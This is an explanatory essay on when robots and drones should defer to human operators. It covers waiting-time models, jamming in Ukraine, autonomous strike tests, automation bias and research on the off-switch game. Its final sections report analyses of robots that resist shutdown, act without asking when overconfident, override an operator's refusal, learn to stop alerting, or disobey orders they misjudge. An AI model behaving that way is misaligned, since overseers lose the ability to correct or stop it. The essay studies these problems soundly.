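- how likely each of them is to answer by a given time
- how much the delay costs the team
- what buying time costs and how much pressure it relieves

For the simple sequence "ask, then decide alone", these estimates fix the moment to stop waiting. Let Q_H be the value of the operator's decision and Q_A the value of the robot's. Let h be the rate at which answers arrive and c(t) the cost of delay per minute after t minutes. Differentiating the group's formula for the value of this sequence shows that the robot should keep waiting as long as

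h × (Q_H − Q_A) > c(t).

The left side is what another minute of waiting gains on average, and the right side is what it costs.

Suppose the operator's decision is worth 100 points and the robot's 60. The operator takes five minutes on average to answer, and the chance of an answer in the next minute is the same however long the robot has already waited. Waiting then gains 40/5 = 8 points per minute on average. Delay loses t² points in total after t minutes (1 after one minute, 4 after two and 16 after four), so the loss grows at 2t points per minute. This rate reaches 8 at four minutes, when the robot should stop waiting and decide.

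| Time limit | Chance of an answer in time | Expected value (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes (robot never asks) | 0% | 60.0 |
| 2 minutes | 33% | 70.1 |
| 4 minutes | 55% | 72.5 |
| 8 minutes | 80% | 68.2 |
| No limit | 100% | 50.0 |

If the robot waits with no time limit, the operator always decides eventually, but the result is worse than if the robot had never asked. The best limit is shorter when the robot's own decision is worth more. It would be eight minutes if that decision were worth 20 points and one minute if it were worth 90.

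A time limit does not always make sense. If the team lost a steady 5 points per minute of delay, waiting would always gain more than it lost, so the robot should wait indefinitely. At a steady 10 points, it should not ask at all. Scerri and colleagues show that a robot that was right to ask has reason to take the decision back only if the losses from delay accelerate or an answer becomes less likely as time passes.

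A robot can sometimes do better by gaining time than by deciding immediately. Suppose that after four minutes it can back into the corridor, and that this makes the penalty for delay grow slowly again, as it did at first. The robot then faces the same sequence as at the start, worth 72.5 points, whereas deciding now would earn it 60. Backing away is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for doing so is less than 12.5 points.

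Four minutes later the same calculation would give the same result, and the robot might keep postponing the decision forever. The group's model can prevent this by giving each postponement a larger penalty than the one before, since people grow more annoyed every time. No number of postponements is right for every situation. In tests with up to 25 possible decision-makers, the best sequences usually had fewer than eight steps. Postponing also helps little when the operator will almost certainly answer soon, or will almost certainly never answer.

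The group set up the calculation as a Markov decision process, which models the possible situations, the actions available in each, and their likely results and rewards. The software uses this model to compute the best action for every situation in advance. The new assistants made many thousands of decisions over several months, and the group judged these decisions consistently sensible, though it was assessing its own system. Users could also override the calculation by forbidding an action or insisting on one. In a robot team, such a constraint could remove the last step, so that the robot never makes certain decisions alone, however long it has waited.

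The Electric Elves paper appeared in 2002, and two years later Scerri and Tambe, with Sycara, used a similar structure for teams of drones and people. The harm from waiting is harder to estimate for robots than for office assistants. The Electric Elves researchers could observe how long their colleagues took to answer, but a robot team entering an unfamiliar building has no record of how quickly an operator under fire replies.

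### Silence and broken links

A robot that gets no answer may not know whether the operator is busy or the link is down. Suppose the two decisions are again worth 100 and 60 points, each minute of delay loses 2 points, and there is an even chance at the start that the link has failed. At first, another minute of waiting gains 4 points, half of the earlier 8. The longer the silence lasts, the more likely it is that the link has failed. After five and a half minutes, the chance that it still works has fallen to one in four, and the gain from another minute has fallen to 2 points. That only matches the loss from delay, so the robot should stop waiting.

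The operator's device could improve on this guess by automatically confirming each request as it arrives. If the robot receives a confirmation, it can keep waiting, because a person may still answer. If no confirmation comes, it can switch at once to a default meant for lost links, such as driving back to the last place where it had a signal.

### Jamming in Ukraine

In war, an enemy can break the link deliberately. A jammer transmits noise on the drone's frequencies so that the drone cannot pick out its operator's signal. Jamming gets easier as the drone flies away from the operator and towards the jammer. If the operator and the jammer transmit with equal power in open air, and the drone is 5 kilometres from the operator and 500 metres from the jammer, the jammer's signal is 100 times stronger when it reaches the drone. The operator is therefore most likely to lose the link near the target,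 shortly before the attack.

Russian jamming has made drones veer off course or crash, and many American models have performed poorly in Ukraine, according to Fortune (2025). The American company Shield AI spent eight months reworking its V-BAT surveillance drone before it passed Ukrainian jamming tests.

Some manufacturers have responded by letting onboard software steer the last part of the flight. The operator marks a target while the video link still works, and the software then follows it in the camera image and steers towards it. The Decoder describes one such device, made by Auterion, that lets a drone attack a previously marked tank after losing contact. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, claimed that every drone with the device hit its target in initial deployments, compared with 20 to 40 per cent of manually controlled drones that lost their connection. He did not expect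 the rate to stay that high. The figures come from the seller, and they compare the device only with drones that had already lost their connection.

In this arrangement the operator still chooses the target, and the drone handles only the tracking. The decision can become outdated in the seconds before impact, for example if the crew climbs out with their hands up, but the drone is carrying out a choice a person made while looking at that tank.

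Other systems leave more to the software. *Drone Swarms Go to War* reports that Ukrainian squads of armed drones, running software from the American startup Swarmer, decide among themselves which will attack first and when. According to *Ukranian Drones*, a reposted press feature, drones under full human control are still far more numerous and cause most battlefield wounds. The feature also reports that no publicly known drone in the war automates every step of a combat mission.

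### The Swedish test of January 2026

A test in Sweden in January 2026 came close to automating every step. The drone, made by the arms company BAE Systems Bofors, was a low-cost loitering munition, a weapon that can circle while it searches for a target. It ran software from the Swedish startup Scaleout. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, a person pressed a button to start the system. The drone then searched for about 200 seconds, located possible targets and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive, completing the mission in under 320 seconds.

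*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports a test in which a drone found, chose and struck a target without using its radio link, though the link stayed up throughout. People had set limits beforehand, including a map of where the drone could operate, and a pilot stood by but did not need to take over. The test did not show how the drone would behave under jamming, when no pilot could stop it.

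Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains the technology using an arctic strike demonstration, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate event. The software scores each detected object on weighted criteria and sends the drone after the one with the highest score. If a higher-scoring target appears during the mission, the drone can switch to it without asking anyone. This gives the drone much more control than tracking a marked tank does, because it may attack an object that no person has seen.

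When the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the target's last known position and looks for it again. The software records when it last saw the target and how confident it was, which Scaleout presents as a basis for deciding whether to continue. The company gives no rule for when the drone should break off. The drone sends a record of its detections to the ground station live if there is a link, and otherwise once the link returns, so the operator may learn what the drone saw only after it has acted.

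In a later demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, Scaleout deliberately cut the connection to a computer in a laboratory in Uppsala. The computer kept analysing images and logging detections, and when the connection returned it sent its most urgent records first. This is useful evidence about data handling, but an armed drone also needs a rule for what it may do while it is out of contact.

### Does jamming make deference impossible?

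A drone that loses its link to the operator cannot get an answer from them. Sharkey raised a similar worry in 2008, and manufacturers now cite lost links as a reason to let drones choose targets. Those who want to keep a person in charge can reply that the drone should turn back, that engineers should protect the link, or that people should set narrow limits before launch.

A drone that returns or aborts when it loses contact stays within the operator's authority, because it does nothing that needed the operator's answer. Search robots may lose only a few minutes this way, since one robot can go back to where the radio works and deliver the request while a teammate keeps watching the door. The rule is a much bigger problem for attack drones, because an enemy who knows it can use a jammer to turn back every drone. A drone carrying explosives also needs somewhere safe to go, and it may not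 find its way there without satellite navigation, which jammers can also block.

Protecting the link would avoid this problem. BAE Systems is developing resilient mesh networks, according to Defence Blog's *BAE Systems maps future where drones lead the fight*. In a mesh, each drone passes on messages for the others, so a request can take another route when one path is jammed. A drone can also trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, though the cable limits the drone's range and can snag. Evidence that a drone withstands jamming may mean that the link held or that the drone flew on without it, and the operator can answer only if the link held. Even a good link will sometimes fail, so the team still needs a default action, though it will use it less often.

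Under narrow advance limits, a person makes the decision before the drone leaves by setting the kind of target, the area and the period. Whether the law allows this for attacks is a separate question. The narrower the limits, the more of the decision stays with the person. If the drone may hit only one marked tank within 20 seconds, there is little time for anything to change, but permission to hit any armoured vehicle within ten square kilometres over the next hour leaves it to deal with whatever arrives, including an armoured ambulance. The limits also depend on the drone's position being measured correctly. Jamming could send it off course and outside the permitted area without its software detecting the error.

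The argument from jamming is therefore strongest for decisions that arise after the link fails and that nobody settled in advance. Suppose a bus stops beside the marked tank. The drone cannot get a decision from its operator, but it can still break off the attack if it detects the bus. If it attacks instead, someone made attacking the default because they judged losing the target to be worse than the risk to the passengers.

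## Whether the operator can decide well when asked

Even when a request gets through and the operator is free, handing over a decision helps only if the operator's answer is better than the robot's. The cost rule treated the operator's chance of error as a known number, but in practice it depends on how much the operator knows about the robot's surroundings, what the robot sends, how it words the request and how many requests the operator has to handle.

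### From the alert to the answer

Suppose an operator is checking a photograph from one robot when another reports a person behind a half-open door. The operator has to leave the photograph, find the second robot on the map and work out which way it is facing, how it got there and where the soldiers are. This builds situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening around the robot and what is likely to happen next. The operator can then judge whether the person is a suspect or a resident, and has to give the robot an instruction it can carry out based on that judgement.

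Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, timed some of these steps during search missions at a CSIRO test site in Brisbane. One operator at a time worked with three or four robots that looked for ropes, helmets, mannequins and other objects. The detection software raised many false alarms, so the operator had to check each detection before submitting it for a point. Operators who were also directing the robots averaged 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection and another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it. When the rules barred them from directing the robots, the first delay fell to 1 minute 8 seconds and the second to 31 seconds.

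Divided attention probably explains only part of this difference. Each operator first did the mission while directing the robots, then repeated it without directing them. The course and the positions of the objects were the same both times, so some detections would have looked familiar on the second run. Robinson and colleagues also note that the operators were not trying to keep these times short.

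Operators may need much longer to understand a whole system than to check one picture. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes people who controlled industrial plants by hand and came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act on minimal information. An unnamed observer quoted by Army Technology says the whole decision cycle in the heat of combat in Ukraine takes five minutes. Answering a request about one doorway requires less background than controlling a chemical plant, but an operator who has just been under fire may know nothing about that doorway.

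Bainbridge suggests that operators can sometimes "buy time" with responses they have practised until they are automatic. An operator of a robot team could have one such response, telling the robot to stay where it is and keep the door in view. This would give the operator time to study the video, if the situation can wait.

### Hard cases and little practice

Bainbridge's main argument is that automation can make the operator's job harder. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of difficult ones. The operator also loses the routine work that kept manual skills from deteriorating. People develop a working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. A formerly expert operator who has spent months watching a machine may therefore take over as a beginner when something has gone wrong and the job demands more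 skill than usual.

Robots that ask for help relieve the operator of constant monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. She concludes that automatic alarms have to do this monitoring, and a robot's trigger for asking is such an alarm. But she also asks who will notice when the alarm fails. If a robot does not flag a difficult decision, the operator gets no alert and has no particular reason to be looking at that robot.

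Improving the trigger can also make the remaining requests harder to answer. If engineers removed the 49 needless requests in the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, the operator would receive only the other 18, all difficult, and would get no practice on easy ones. Bainbridge observes that frequent alarms at least give operators experience, and that the most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Needless requests are still poor training, because the operator also learns from them to expect that nothing is wrong.

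Bainbridge also points out that a computer can weigh more factors than a person in less time. An operator who has to approve its decisions therefore cannot check its reasoning as it works and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for judging the result. This is a serious objection to having an operator approve the routes of ten robots. It is weaker in the case of the man with the rifle, because a person who sees enough of the scene may well recognise a farmer when the software cannot.

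### What the robot lets the operator see

A remote operator knows only what the robot's sensors record and its software passes on. One of the operators in Brisbane told Robinson and colleagues that he had no direct way of knowing when a robot had a motor fault. He found out when he checked on that robot and saw that it had not moved. The other operator knew from experience that a Spot could catch a foot between some large rocks on the course, but the robot's map was too coarse to show the gaps. He said that in an unfamiliar place he would not know enough to keep a robot out of danger.

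Sending the original images gives the operator a chance to correct errors in the software's interpretation. In one mission, the software missed an object that was visible in another camera frame. In another, an operator found an object by searching the map around a detection that was slightly off. An operator with only a list of labels could not have corrected either error. In a GZERO Media interview about the war in Ukraine, the interviewee describes a case in which software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody was killed. People noticed the mistake, so they must have had information besides the label.

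The wording of a request also affects what the operator considers. A robot might send "Armed man at door, 98 per cent confidence. Approve?" The operator then starts from the robot's interpretation and only has to agree. The robot could instead report a person at the door with a long object in one hand, seen from one side, who has not moved for 40 seconds. This message takes longer to read, but it leaves the interpretation to the operator and makes clear that the robot has seen the person from only one angle.

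A robot can also limit the operator's decision by choosing which options to show. A War on the Rocks commentary (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but gives the system's recommendation too much weight. When the system narrows the options first, the commander may not know there was a choice. A robot that offers a short list of actions, as KnowNo does, creates the same problem if the right action is missing. Its operator needs a way to reject the whole list and to look at the scene without the list.

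### When people improve on the robot

Operators with good information can still make things worse by stepping in at the wrong time or in the wrong way. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 27 people at CSIRO and Monash University. Participants watched four recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels, each with a built-in failure, such as the robot getting stuck in a narrow passage. They could step in once per recording by placing a waypoint. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to measure how much ground the robot covered.

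The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants. The novices reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped near a wall, while the others gave the robot more time to recover. Even the others may have stepped in too early, since one experienced participant thought afterwards that the robot would have corrected itself if given more time.

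The robot explored more area with help from experienced and intermediate participants than it did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference (p = 0.13), and some of their waypoints reduced the area explored. In one of the four recordings, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made good progress until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this error.

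The novices were nevertheless about as confident in their interventions as the experienced participants, with average ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, while the intermediate participants averaged 4.2. A robot team that chose which operator to ask based on confidence would therefore often choose badly. But only 19 people gave confidence ratings, and the experienced group was very small. The main statistical tests also appear to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, so the differences are probably less certain than the p-values suggest.

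The missions in Brisbane tested the same question with real robots and two expert operators, each with about 100 earlier runs of experience. Robinson and colleagues analysed 16 missions, of which four were earlier runs in caves and 12 formed a controlled comparison. In six of the 12, the operator could direct the robots at any time. In the other six, the robots chose their own routes, but the operator still confirmed the detections, so a person judged the evidence in every mission.

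Robinson and colleagues report that the supervised teams found 90 of 96 objects and the autonomous teams found 81. The lists for the individual missions add up to only 79 for the autonomous teams, apparently because the published total includes two objects that the operator confirmed after time had run out. Each row below shows two missions by the same operator on the same course.

| Missions | Objects found with an operator directing (of 16) | Objects found by robots exploring alone (of 16) |
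|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |

Most of the difference comes from missions 5 and 6, where the researchers had added an obstacle that left only a narrow gap. The robots could not easily get past it alone, but the operator steered them through. In missions 11 and 12, both teams found everything, and the robots exploring alone finished about four minutes sooner. An expert's help was therefore very valuable at one obstacle but made little difference on most of the courses. This pattern suits a robot that asks for help only when it needs it.

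The operators also described times when their involvement did harm. During an earlier cave run, they didn't trust the software and took manual control, and the robots rolled over and were damaged. One operator said that trouble with the robots had put him in a worse mood and made him want to intervene more often. Steering one robot also meant ignoring the others. After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they trusted the robots more and would intervene less.

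In both studies, people mostly had to decide for themselves when to help. Novices made this decision too early, and a robot that asks at the right moment would spare them from making it. Most of the 27 participants said they would prefer the robot to ask, and this preference was strongest among novices. But novices would still have to decide how to answer, and they often pointed their waypoints in directions that led to detours.

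### Too much trust and too little

An operator may also follow the robot's advice when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each and some or all of the aircraft's features obscured. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from what the survey described as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether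 the advice was right and whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They changed it more often when the picture was harder and when the adviser had been extensively tested. They followed human advisers more often than AI advisers when the adviser had been extensively tested, but followed AI advisers more often when the adviser was still in training.

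Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of it into one index. The estimated chance of changing an answer after advice from the AI was 20 per cent for people with the lowest scores, 25 per cent for those with somewhat higher scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. They suggest that people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand AI, while those who know more are aware of its limits. Few participants scored near the top, however, so the estimate there is less certain.

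The experiment's main measure counts changed answers after good advice as well as bad, so a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake. The participants also did little better than chance in practice, getting an average of 2.65 of the five pictures right when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart may reasonably follow almost any advice, but a trained operator who does so gives up a useful judgement.

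Recent studies of military personnel found less automation bias than many people had feared. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with the general public. The cadets were less than half as likely to follow mistaken advice, Defense One (2026) reports, although the paper gives reasons to expect officers to be more prone to the bias, including pressure to decide quickly and a lack of technical training. The cadets also scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI. West Point had made AI a special academic focus in 2024–25, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that this teaching caused the difference.

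*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports an even more direct test, in which researchers built a replica of a real AI system that supports targeting decisions and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). One of the researchers writes in a Carnegie Endowment article (2026), which appears to describe the same research, that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. The researcher also argues that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence.

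These experiments are good evidence that soldiers don't automatically accept whatever a machine proposes. They don't show how the same people would behave after hundreds of correct recommendations on a long shift, when checking has come to seem pointless. Aversion to a machine's advice can also be dangerous. If the robot correctly reports that the man at the door is unarmed, an operator who distrusts it may get him killed. Research is still under way. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a follow-up experiment on battlefield decisions that it ran because a pilot study had recommended more careful controls.

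Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show how an organisation's practices can affect operators' decisions, which the experiments leave out. American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn, who draw partly on a 2004 British Ministry of Defence report, write that failures in the system's automated tracking and its identification of friendly aircraft contributed to both accidents. An error in the automated decision aid set off a series of human and machine failures, and an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings made matters worse. A crew that follows such a practice may accept a false identification because the organisation has taught it to, whatever its members think of machines. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly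 calls it a myth that the main risks of military AI lie in the technology itself.

### Approval in name only

Even an operator with good judgement and the right amount of trust needs time for each decision. *Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief opinion paper on the war in Ukraine, argues that human approval can continue as a formality after the conditions that made it meaningful have gone. Its main example is Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that analyses drone and camera video and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets and decide where to use scarce weapons. The paper asks when exhausted analysts begin to "rubber-stamp" recommendations they cannot properly reassess.

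At 12,000 a week, a new item arrives about every 50 seconds, day and night. If each one took five minutes to review, the week's output would take 1,000 hours, or 25 people working 40 hours each. The number of targets therefore makes approval meaningless only if commanders assign too few reviewers or try to act on everything the software finds. The Cipher Brief identifies a risk but does not show that it has occurred in Ukraine, because it does not report how many analysts review the output, how long they spend on each item or how often they reject one.

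Armies have a strong incentive to use fewer people. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using software called Maven Smart System, did the targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. They also quote Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Both statements can be true, but if the amount of work was the same, each person on the smaller team was responsible for a hundred times as much.

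The Cipher Brief adds that rubber-stamping has already happened in Gaza, though it offers no evidence. In the best-known press account, published in 2024, unnamed intelligence officers told the Israeli magazine +972 that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person whom software had marked as a militant before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants and says its systems are only tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. The reluctance of the Israeli personnel in the targeting experiments does not settle whether rubber-stamping happened, because they were judging scenarios in a study, not a long list of targets during a war.

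### Slowing down a hasty approval

One remedy is to show the operator the evidence first and the robot's recommendation only after the operator has formed a view. If the two disagree, the operator has a reason to look again. Horowitz and Kahn's participants worked in this order, and they still changed nearly a quarter of their answers. No group in the experiment saw the advice first, so the results don't show how much the order helped. Forming a view first also takes extra effort. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer advice made overall performance worse, because the operators made every decision themselves anyway and then had to check the computer too. The extra effort is easier to justify for a few grave decisions than for routine ones, such as what to do about a blocked corridor.

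It is less clear that explaining the robot's reasoning reduces hasty approval. In *Black Box Warfare*, explanations reduced algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use a system's advice. That is useful if the advice is good. The abstract does not report whether explanations helped people spot bad advice, and a fluent explanation of a wrong label could make the error more convincing.

Designers could also set a minimum review time by disabling the approval button for, say, one minute, though none of these studies tested this. Operators might still wait out the delay without looking at the evidence. Bainbridge describes a similar failure in industrial plants, where managers made operators keep a written log so that they would pay attention, and the operators wrote down the numbers without noticing what they were. Requiring the operator to mark the weapon in the picture before approving might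 work better, since that is hard to do without looking. Any minimum review time also lengthens the queue. In the earlier team of five robots, raising the average answer time from 1.5 minutes to 3 would increase the average wait from 1.1 minutes to 4.4.

A cap on requests or approvals protects the operator's time more directly. The Cipher Brief proposes limiting how many priority alerts a person can receive in a given period and merging duplicates automatically. With a cap of 12 approvals an hour, for example, an operator would have an average of five minutes for each. The team would then need a safe default action for any request beyond the cap.

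The closest practical evidence for caps comes from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, the robotics competition on which the Brisbane missions were based. In the final, teams could submit at most 45 reports to find 40 hidden objects, so a team could make only five mistakes and still find them all. Robinson and colleagues write that such limits forced teams to review detections thoroughly before submitting them. The CSIRO team also programmed its robots to track each detected object over time, which greatly reduced the number of candidate reports without making the detectors less sensitive. However, the competition had no comparison group without a cap, and its operators learned immediately whether each report was correct, which a soldier who approves a target may never learn.

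The Cipher Brief also recommends treating approval rates near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning sign and auditing how often people overrule the software. This is sensible, but an approval rate means little unless the auditor knows how often the software is wrong. If 4 of 200 recommendations are wrong, an operator who catches every error approves 98 per cent, and one who checks nothing approves 100 per cent. An auditor could easily mistake that difference for chance.

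Drills with planted errors would separate the two operators much more clearly. If trainers insert 20 wrong recommendations, the careless operator approves all of them, while one who catches nine errors in ten rejects 18. This gives the trainers an estimate of how often the operator misses an error, which designers need to decide when a robot should ask. Bainbridge warns against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they will stop trusting it. Trainers can reduce this risk by planting the errors in a simulator, where she recommends operators practise anyway, and by telling them afterwards which errors were planted.

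A simulator can contain only the errors its designers thought of. An operator who has practised with software that mislabels coats as people may still approve a strike on a farmer whom it correctly labels as armed. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching people general strategies for unfamiliar problems as well as set responses to known ones. For the operator of a robot team, one such strategy would be to ask for a view from a second robot before approving any irreversible action.

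## Why the robots would ask at all and accept the answer

An operator's good judgement is no help if the robots never ask for it or ignore the answer. A hand-coded robot asks and obeys because an engineer programmed it to, for example with a rule to stop at every armed person and wait for a reply. Other robots learn their behaviour from a score, or estimate the score of each possible action and choose the highest, so they defer only if deferring scores well.

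### How a score can teach silence

Jiang and colleagues trained an alert policy for exploring robots in which an alert loses a point if the operator ignores it and the robot then makes progress anyway. Suppose a robot gets moving again without help four times out of five. An unanswered alert then earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6 points on average, so training with an operator who seldom answers would teach the robot to send fewer alerts. The designers want fewer alerts when the robot is only looking for a way round a table.

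In training, the same scoring would discourage the robot from asking outside an occupied bedroom, where it already has no incentive to ask. If it asks anyway and the operator correctly tells it to wait, it explores nothing new, and the alert loses a point because no progress followed. Designers could award points for correct refusals, but a person would have to identify them, because the amount of area explored does not show which refusals were correct.

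### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a score-maximising robot would let a person switch it off. It starts from the concern that a robot cannot reach its goal once it is off, so it may have a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody programmed it to protect itself.

In their game, the robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's score is the result's value to the human, which the robot is unsure of.

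Suppose an action is worth +10 points with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 points on average, and stopping is worth 0. A perfect operator would allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average.

An operator who is wrong with probability q blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones. Deferring is then worth

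0.6 × 10 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × 20 × q = 6 − 14q.

Deferring is better than stopping while q is below 6/14, or about 0.43. If the operator decides by tossing a coin, q is 0.5 and deferring is worth −1, because the answer contains no information about the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly point out that a robot never gains by waiting if it treats the off switch as a chance event, like lightning.

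Deferring to a perfect operator is provably never worse than acting or stopping, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

### Why a confident robot does not ask

Now suppose the robot is 99 per cent sure the action is worth +10. Acting is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7 points. Deferring to a perfect operator is worth 9.9, so the robot should still ask. But deferring to an operator who errs 5 per cent of the time is worth only about 9.4, so the robot acts without asking. By its estimates, that operator would block a good action far more often than prevent a bad one.

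| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Deferring is best if the operator errs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 0.2% |

The robot bases this calculation on its own confidence, so a wrongly certain robot has no incentive to ask, even when it should. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that an action is good, but such actions are good only 60 per cent of the time. Acting is actually worth −2 points, while deferring to the operator, who errs 5 per cent of the time, is worth 5.3. The robot calculates that it gains 0.3 points by acting without asking, but it actually loses 7.3.

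The robot may also have no reason to accept the answer. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is final once the robot has waited. Suppose instead that the robot could still go ahead after the same operator said no. A robot that was 60 per cent confident would drop to about 7 per cent confidence. Going ahead would then be worth −17.8, so it would stop. A robot that was 99 per cent confident would drop only to 84 per cent, and it would go ahead because doing so would still be worth about +5.2. The designers of such a robot would have to make it ask and make the answer binding.

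Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about an action's value form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the better of the other two choices is

σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here s is the average rate at which the operator's chance of approving rises with the action's true value, and c is the probability that the operator overrules what the robot would otherwise do. The first part grows when the robot is less certain or the operator is better at telling good actions from bad ones. The second is what the robot would lose if someone overruled it at random. In their example, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and whether the toddler pressed the switch would have little to do with danger.

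*The Off-Switch Game* also shows why designers cannot solve the problem by making a robot doubt everything. In its simulations, extra uncertainty gave the robot more reason to defer, but the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerated doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

The bell curve and the particular pattern of human error are simplifying assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes them and finds that, for any beliefs and any pattern of error, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

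### When asking has a price or the operator knows less

The original game has no penalty for asking. The robot that is 99 per cent sure gains only 0.2 points by asking a perfect operator, so a penalty of more than 0.2 points per request would remove its reason to ask. At 60 per cent confidence, the penalty would have to exceed 6 points. If designers penalise requests to protect a busy operator, the most confident robots will therefore stop asking first, including those that are wrongly confident.

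*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) sets separate penalties for asking and for overseeing. If the machine asks and the human approves without looking, the payoff is the same as if it had not asked, minus the penalty for asking. A robot that learned from these payoffs would stop asking an operator who approves its requests without looking.

Even a human who reasons perfectly may lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of a software assistant that has obtained code to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, while the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code earns these points:

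| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human cannot tell whether the code is legacy or modern. The human's best plan is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code would average −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it would average +2. This plan earns 1 point on average. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75, so the human is also better off when the assistant doesn't ask about legacy code.

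If a robot could pass on everything it knew, the human could make every decision without loss. A robot that sends its full video therefore has more reason to defer than one that sends only a label, provided the operator can take in what the video shows. But partial improvements can reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which the best plan includes less deference when the human is better informed or when the robot and human gain a limited channel for messages.

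*Human Control* (2023) gives a set of conditions under which a robot that learns human preferences will shut down when it should. One is that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown, and another is that the robot knows what the human has observed. The second would be hard to meet in a team, because a robot may not know what the operator has just learned from the other robots.

### The debate over obedience

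A simpler way to get robots to accept answers is to make them follow every order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what would be lost by doing this. In its model, a human gives an order at each step, and the robot uses the orders so far to estimate what the human wants. The robot then takes the action that looks best under that estimate, even if the human ordered a different one.

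"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that complete obedience is the best policy only if the human always gives the best order. Otherwise, a robot with an accurate model of the human can do better by sometimes disobeying. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

This advantage depends on the robot's model of what the human cares about. Milli and colleagues tested robots whose models left out some features the human cared about. These robots obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Suppose a search robot's model covers only distance and time. If the operator sends it the long way round to avoid waking a family, no combination of distance and time makes the order sensible, so the robot treats it as a mistake and takes the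 short way. Adding irrelevant features to the model did less harm, because it made the robots more obedient and they still outperformed one that followed every order.

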